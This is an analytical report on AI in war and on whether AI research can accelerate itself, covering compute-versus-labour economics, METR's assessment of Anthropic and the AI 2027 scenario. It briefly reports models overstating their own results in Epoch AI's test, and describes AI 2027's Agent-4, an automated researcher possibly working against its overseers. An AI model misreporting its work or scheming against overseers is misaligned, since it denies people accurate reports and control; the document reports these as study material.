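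Critics also blame speed for the worst error of the war. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings suggest that the targeting data were about nine years old, from a time when the building belonged to a military compound. Oktenli argues that speeding up the targeting process removed the time in which somebody would have checked the data. He concedes that such errors are older than AI, and the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so how much AI contributed remains uncertain. Either way, he wants every process, however fast, to require people to confirm that the data are current.

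Conley's small team put together its warning tool on the first day of fighting, which suggests that a unit in danger can adopt AI almost at once if the software and data are already there. The Pentagon as a whole moved much more slowly. It missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. In May it had raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, but without a matching increase in the staff and facilities to evaluate them. Kane and Chaudhry warn that troops who can't tell when a model will fail will learn to work around it.

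## Whether AI research can accelerate without more computing power

Armies can only adopt what laboratories produce, so both accounts depend on assumptions about how quickly AI can improve. Their first technical disagreement is over what happens when machines supply almost unlimited research labour but the number of chips stays the same. If the extra labour keeps speeding up progress, within a year or two a laboratory could be developing AI faster than any ministry can adopt it. If the automated researchers don't have enough chips, progress jumps once and further gains depend on new data centres.

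### Researchers and chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is fairly high on a farm that can make up for a shortage of tractors by hiring people with spades, and close to zero at a taxi firm with ten cars, which gains nothing from a hundredth driver.

AI research needs labour to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Extra researchers can reduce the computing power needed by choosing experiments more carefully, catching bugs before a run and learning from smaller tests, but they still have to run some experiments.

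The standard formula for output from the two inputs is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is the computing power for research, $L$ is labour, $\gamma$ (gamma) is the weight on computing power and $\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

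Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, so output is also 1. Labour then grows a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output barely doubles:

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 1.98$$

With an elasticity of 2, it grows about thirtyfold:

$$F = \left(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{100}\right)^2 = 5.5^2 \approx 30$$

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 1 million times the labour | Ceiling |
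|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work accelerated. Any elasticity below 1 caps output, but the cap can be very high. A laboratory with an elasticity of 0.9 would eventually stall, perhaps after a larger speed-up than most scenarios assume.

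### Evidence from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this formula into a model of algorithmic progress. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is possible if $r$, the returns to research effort, is high enough. With an elasticity below 1, research output approaches its ceiling, and an explosion requires each proportional improvement to be easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

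They estimate the elasticity from how companies changed their use of researchers and computing power as prices changed. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips, and companies respond by using four times as much computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Their data have 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

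Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 2.58, which makes labour an excellent substitute for chips. But a test on a small model may reveal little about what works in the largest ones. They therefore also estimated a version that divides a laboratory's research computing power by the size of its main training runs, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments it can afford. If both grow tenfold, that number stays the same. The elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour cannot substitute for computing power.

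The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which particularly weakens the second version. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and pay websites.

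The baseline estimate is also less robust than it looks. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu say their checks give qualitatively similar results, but 0.89 is below the threshold that matters most in their model.

### How small an experiment can be

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't affect whether progress explodes, but an AI that kept getting better at it would, because the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

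Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, so extra labour can raise research output without limit. In their median case, thirty times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies that by another 5.5. The 900-fold increase in labour therefore gives a speed-up of about 15. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, research output would not quite double, however many researchers the laboratory added. Their results thus depend heavily on the choice of elasticity, which they acknowledge is an important assumption.

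They draw some support from the *AI 2027* team's interviews with AI researchers, who thought they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests progress slows much less than proportionally when computing power is cut. But the answers are guesses about a tenfold cut, and a workforce 900 times as large would cut each researcher's share by a factor of 900.

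Limited computing power makes it especially hard to find algorithms that give large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with the "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. In his invented numbers, the design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An automated researcher that saw only the small run might abandon one of the best ideas in the field. Testing the design at several sizes could reveal that the gain grows with scale. These tests would need far less computing power than a full run, but they would still use chips that other automated researchers were waiting for.

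### Both more capable and cheaper to run

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that people must do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the fixed stock of chips does no more work in total, so each task gets less of it. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough to outweigh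 the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Each has its own version of $r$, which must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines several estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, while the research workforce grew about 2.4 times a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the first growth rate divided by the second is

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

which is only just enough.

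Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. Given how human working time is distributed across the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of this progress that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

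Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading that 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how wide a range one allows for each input. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a more robust result.

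Estimates of how quickly AI becomes more efficient differ widely. One, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, implies a gain of more than threefold a year. Researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations found that improvements that work equally well at any scale added up to only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year. This second figure is probably too low for a laboratory that already trains very large models, because such a laboratory can also use improvements that depend on scale.

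The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and counts only the chips that run automated researchers. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, many of the simulated explosions would stall for lack of experiments. On the other hand, Tadepalli treats AI judgement better than any human researcher's only as an efficiency gain, so the model excludes much of what *AI 2027* relies on.

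### Work that nobody can specify

Tadepalli's capability estimate suggests how an intelligence explosion could continue even if some tasks are hard to automate and people remain essential to AI research at every stage, provided their share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. With the elasticity of 0.61 between tasks that Tadepalli uses, halving the human share raises the ceiling on research output almost sixfold.

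Narayanan expects a different bottleneck. In a September 2026 note, he predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and METR can only time tasks that somebody has already specified. Deciding which problem a team should work on may take a research director ten minutes, yet it could be automated later than a programming task that takes a month. Tadepalli's high figure for capability is therefore least reliable for the tasks that Narayanan considers decisive.

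Narayanan also worries that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same models. A million copies of one system could then contribute fewer independent ideas than expected for their number. Developers could vary the copies' training and instructions, but it is unclear how much variety that would produce.

### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues' warning that the internet is growing too slowly applies to today's methods of learning. Besides generating their own practice problems, AI systems might find ways to learn more from the same data. Davidson and Houlden note that people become experts after about a billion seconds of experience, with perhaps one useful piece of data per second. They roughly estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes a ten-thousandth of the computation that might be needed to train the first fully automated researcher. Much more efficient learning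 is evidently possible, though evolution gave the brain a head start and nobody knows how soon AI could find an equivalent method.

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation with his colleague James Tillman, that a lack of data would not stop an intelligence explosion. They also discuss whether it might produce AI that excels in the laboratory but disappoints outside it, which would support the view that adoption sets the pace.

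A laboratory can use more efficient training to build a better model, to finish sooner, or both. Suppose a large run takes twelve weeks and the laboratory makes training eight times as efficient. It can use the whole gain for a better model and still wait twelve weeks, or it can cut the run to six weeks and still train with the equivalent of four times the original computing power. As progress speeds up, it would have to use more of each gain to shorten runs, which would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent one.

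### Better algorithms on a growing stock of chips

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each. Three earlier versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

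Kaplan's figures weaken the idea that every advance needs a much larger training run. They don't show that algorithms can advance without more chips, because laboratories also use chips to discover the algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure, annualized, is about ninety times the 2023 figure. Much of the money pays for serving customers, but the company's researchers have not been working with a fixed stock of chips.

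People who expect an intelligence explosion also treat chips as a constraint. Larsen and Dean (2026), who both worked on *AI 2027*, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year.

### A trial that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly. A good trial would give teams of AI agents the same research problem, separately vary the number of agents and the number of chips for experiments, and test the resulting algorithms in a large training run.

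The most informative trial would compare ten times the labour with a hundred times the labour on the same chips. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase raises output to 1.82 times its starting level and the second raises it only to 1.98 times, a further gain of 9 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to 4.3 times its starting level and then to 30 times, a further sevenfold gain. A difference that large should be visible even in noisy results. But today's agents are worse than the best researchers at choosing experiments, so a disappointing result might reflect poor judgement rather than a shortage of chips. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

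Companies could also use a method proposed by Davidson to check how far growing training runs have inflated estimates of $r$. In an example that again uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model, so the 2026 algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. The company then uses the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only $10^{25}$ operations, and finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match it. Estimates of $r$ should use this 2.5-fold gain because it is measured at a fixed scale.

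Davidson expects the actual correction to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before training runs have grown much. But even a small correction matters when the estimates are so close to the threshold. In his invented example, the correction lowers an $r$ of 1.2 to about 0.9.

Outsiders also need to know how companies divide their chips between experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures and gives a first set from inside the company. Larsen and Dean want all AI companies to disclose these figures regularly and independent auditors to check them. A few years of audited figures from several companies would let Whitfill and Wu replace the guessed ratio behind both of their estimates.

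## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Controlled trials would take months, but one company's records already give some idea of how much AI speeds up research. From August to October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic with access to its internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic cut from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

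### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

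Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By this measure, the scores of new Claude models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

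Progress might also have jumped once, when Anthropic built its Mythos models, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this view is defensible based on released models alone, but that the unreleased models make it much harder to defend. A pseudonymous LessWrong commenter redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a combination of the two also fits well, with scores jumping at Mythos and then rising 1.63 times as fast as before.

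| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| One jump, then faster growth (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower and covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. It also depends on the comparison period, because Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. The evidence favours a real acceleration, but "twice as fast" is the middle of a wide range, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with it.

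### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

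In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Even if researchers do work faster, they may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

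A large gain for each researcher can nevertheless be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that better software and more training compute each contributed half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

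$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, tripling output through labour alone takes $3^2 = 9$ times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the overall speed-up, Cotra puts the necessary gain in labour at four to nine times. It must have grown to perhaps ten times by now, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak evidence because the calculation is rough and people answered the polls with emoji.

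The same calculation bears on whether a shortage of chips holds research back. A threefold gain from labour alone would rule out an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and chips with equal weights, which allows at most a doubling. Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the strong bottleneck views some economists hold look wrong, though chips could still become the constraint later.

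But labour may not have acted alone. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is computing power for research. If labour does all the work, tripling software progress requires about 7.4 times as much of it. If the company expands chips and labour together, three times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can keep its training runs on trend while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments.

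This question of credit matters to the case for a software-driven explosion. AI may well have prompted Anthropic to put more chips into research, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could not have done the same. The more the recent acceleration depended on extra chips, the less evidence it provides about what software could do without them.

Outsiders cannot settle this question from what Anthropic has allowed METR to publish. The company removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly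 how much.

### What the agents can do, and where they fail

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. It varied widely by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

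If these tasks made up all of OpenAI's research, took equal time and could be checked instantly, the bottleneck rule would cap the speed-up at about 1.3 times in March and 1.85 times in October. The true effect could be quite different because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably favour those the agents can handle. Agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have found time for.

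METR's task-length measurements also show rapid improvement. In March 2025, the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they managed up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original measurements and 3.6 months now. The two sets of tasks differ, but the figures suggest that progress was already very fast and has sped up only a little.

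The same update tested models on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. Reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is much harder to use for choosing a research direction.

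In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

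Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from other researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

These failures are consistent with METR's account of Anthropic. If people supply the ideas and AI implements them in an hour instead of two days, research can go much faster without the AI inventing anything. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. The failures are evidence against an easy step from this kind of help to full automation. As implementation gets faster, judgement about what to try makes up more of the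 remaining work, and the models did worst at that.

### A sudden improvement in OpenAI's base models

Data from a second company, OpenAI, show a much sharper break. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning and other later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports this loss for the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*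 (2026).

OpenAI might have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong commenter argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described that model in much the same way. The commenter does not claim to have proved this, but it is a good explanation for why the line was nearly flat and then suddenly fell. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He also mentions worries that the sample of code is small and that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though he doubts the latter.

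Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. That curve has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two curves come from different texts, so their levels can't be compared.

Capability scores cast further doubt on the sevenfold figure. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes. In Kaplan's figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet, scores rise while loss stays almost the same. The loss data show that pretraining has started improving quickly again, but not that AI caused this or that research as a whole is going seven times faster.

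### How the forecasters changed their minds

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put the full automation of coding in early 2027. The team has since revised its forecasts several times, and its timelines lengthened during 2025. By early 2026, soon after the team released a new forecasting model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. A different way of averaging gives 75 per cent, but the team preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute and would have dominated the higher one. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Scores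 on a well-known programming benchmark were behind, at 74.5 per cent by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85.

AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In a randomised trial run by METR, open-source programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. A year and a half later, METR attributed most of a twofold acceleration to AI.

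That finding changed the team's mind more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, all the contributors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The team now also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

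Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. This matches METR's two guesses if one attributes 80 per cent of a twofold speedup to AI on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. The same calculation gives 1.23 for a total speedup of 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, and 2.4 for a speedup of 3. Any forecast that relies on the 1.7 estimate is therefore uncertain across that range.

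They support the new date with several methods. Extending the recent trend in research ability gives the second half of 2027, while extending the gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. They also took their existing forecasting model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of that model, less than three months old, had given a chance below 4 per cent of such a speed-up by November. That is a reason to distrust the model, including the few simulations that matched. The team discusses what the model got wrong. The other methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data and its staff's reports, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

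### Twice as fast is not yet an explosion

One year's average can't show whether progress is still accelerating. Suppose two laboratories each make as much progress in one year as they used to make in two. The first works at twice its old pace throughout, while the second works at 1.6 times its old pace for six months and 2.4 times for the next six. If both patterns continue, the first will make another two years' worth of progress the following year. The second will keep speeding up by half every six months, reaching 3.6 and then 5.4 times its old pace, and will make four and a half years' worth. After only the first year, the two would be hard to distinguish with estimates as uncertain as METR's.

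Cotra explains that AI would have to keep becoming more useful just to hold progress at twice its old pace, because ideas would get harder to find more quickly while hiring still added people at about the old rate. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its earlier speed. If that contribution grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, progress would keep accelerating, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

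METR's estimate is also weak evidence about whether $r$, the returns to research effort, would be above 1 in a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic still has human researchers and a growing supply of chips. Davidson therefore examines each link in the feedback loop separately. He finds much stronger evidence than before that a more capable model supplies more research labour. The evidence that extra labour leads to more useful research is only somewhat stronger, because chips could still run short and the value of some algorithms can be seen only in ever larger training runs. He only slightly raises his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces, partly because reinforcement learning had temporarily made progress easier.

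*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details from the published assessment. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he used to and considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, though he is less confident of one than the *AI 2027* team. Even if the feedback loop never accelerates, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

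## What lies between a laboratory lead and national power

A laboratory that gets years ahead of its rivals has, at first, only better software. That software adds to a country's power once someone uses it to break into enemy networks, advise commanders or design things that factories can build. Research-driven scenarios describe the laboratory's lead in detail but cover these uses only briefly, while adoption-driven scenarios focus on the uses and usually assume that AI must leave the laboratory through ordinary procurement.

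### From automated research to robot factories

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 OpenBrain's managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an automated researcher that may be working against them. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In late 2026, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models. Procurement hardly matters after that, because the company keeps its best models for its own research.

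The events below come from the shared part of the story and the race ending, except where the table names the slowdown ending.

| Date | Event | Delay left out |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The Pentagon sees Agent-2 and judges it a critical advantage in cyberwarfare | Independent testing |
| May 2027 | A contract gives OpenBrain's staff two months to get security clearances, and most succeed | Backlogs in background checks |
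| October 2027 | Officials join a committee that oversees the company | Legislation and lawsuits |
| November 2027 (slowdown) | The president closes five rival AGI projects and has most of their chips sold to OpenBrain | Court challenges |
| December 2027 | Cabinet members and military leaders consult Agent-5, a superintelligence | Security approval |
| 2028 | The armed forces adopt Agent-5 widely | Budgets, training and doctrine |
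| 2028 | Special economic zones waive red tape, and output reaches a million robots a month by December | Permits and construction |
| 2029 | Both countries have insect-sized attack drones and new missile interceptors | Physical experiments and field trials |

Some friction remains in both endings. In the race ending, new medicines still pass through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, even with a superintelligence at work. In the slowdown ending, "the bottleneck is physical" once AI starts designing robots. Its rough calculation is that American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. By the same arithmetic, making a million robots a month would take every car factory in the country. The slowdown ending projects that output by mid-2028, about five months after the government announces the zones.

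Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that a self-contained robot economy would double in about a year. At that rate, production would take more than three years to grow from 100,000 robots a month to a million. They expect faster growth because the zones can buy parts and labour from the rest of the economy, but the scenario depends on a great deal of this outside supply. The industrial dates also seem only loosely tied to research progress. Superintelligence arrives four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, yet production is projected to reach a million robots a month about half a year earlier.

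In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander defends the idea of rapid industrial transformation with the example of Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the American government during the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, strong political support and experience of running factories, and Alexander expects a superintelligence to obtain all three. *AI 2027* allows one year for a similar transformation, a figure about which Alexander admits he is sceptical.

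### Ways round the purchasing office

Adoption-driven scenarios tend to overlook internal deployment, which is a laboratory's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain using 6 per cent of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and another 25 per cent for experiments. This work needs no outside customers, so a survey of AI use among firms would miss nearly all of it. The British government misses it too, because OpenBrain's agreement to share models with the government's AI institute before deployment defined deployment as release outside the company.

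METR's findings at Anthropic show that internal use can speed up real research, but it cannot supply every kind of experience. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* makes an objection similar to Narayanan's, that *AI 2027* leaves no time to learn from the outside world. Waymo's self-driving car project goes back about 20 years, yet its engineers did not foresee that idle cars in a San Francisco car park would honk at one another at night. Such surprises matter most for AI that has to run an army's supply lines on its first day.

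Cyber operations can also bypass procurement, because they need little new hardware. Alexander expects hacking to be among the first AI skills to matter between states. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal Agent-2 by copying about 4 per cent of it from each of some 25 servers. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours, but Chinese intelligence had already spent years infiltrating the company. The United States retaliates but does little serious damage, because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

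AI might also do much of its own integration. By May 2028 in the slowdown ending, AI systems phone every supplier, watch factory workers through cameras and tell them how to install each machine. *The industrial explosion* expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automated factories because it requires only better software. AI-directed labour could spread quickly, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would limit the pace.

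Finally, governments have emergency powers. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can make companies fill government orders first. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the same law much more broadly, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. *AI 2027 Response* counters that the other AI companies' political influence would complicate any such nationalisation. Emergency powers also speed up paperwork more than construction, and Willow Run took three years even with the backing of a wartime government.

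### How long the delays last

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permits. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, which they treat as the extreme case. Permits can take longer than construction. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental reviews of major federal projects took a median of three and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although many private factories don't need such a review.

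There is no typical time for securing political consent, but it could move the dates further than any other friction. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that superintelligence then arrives in 2040 rather than in the next few years. Even so, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s, so AI can keep spreading through the economy while governments hold back the most advanced research.

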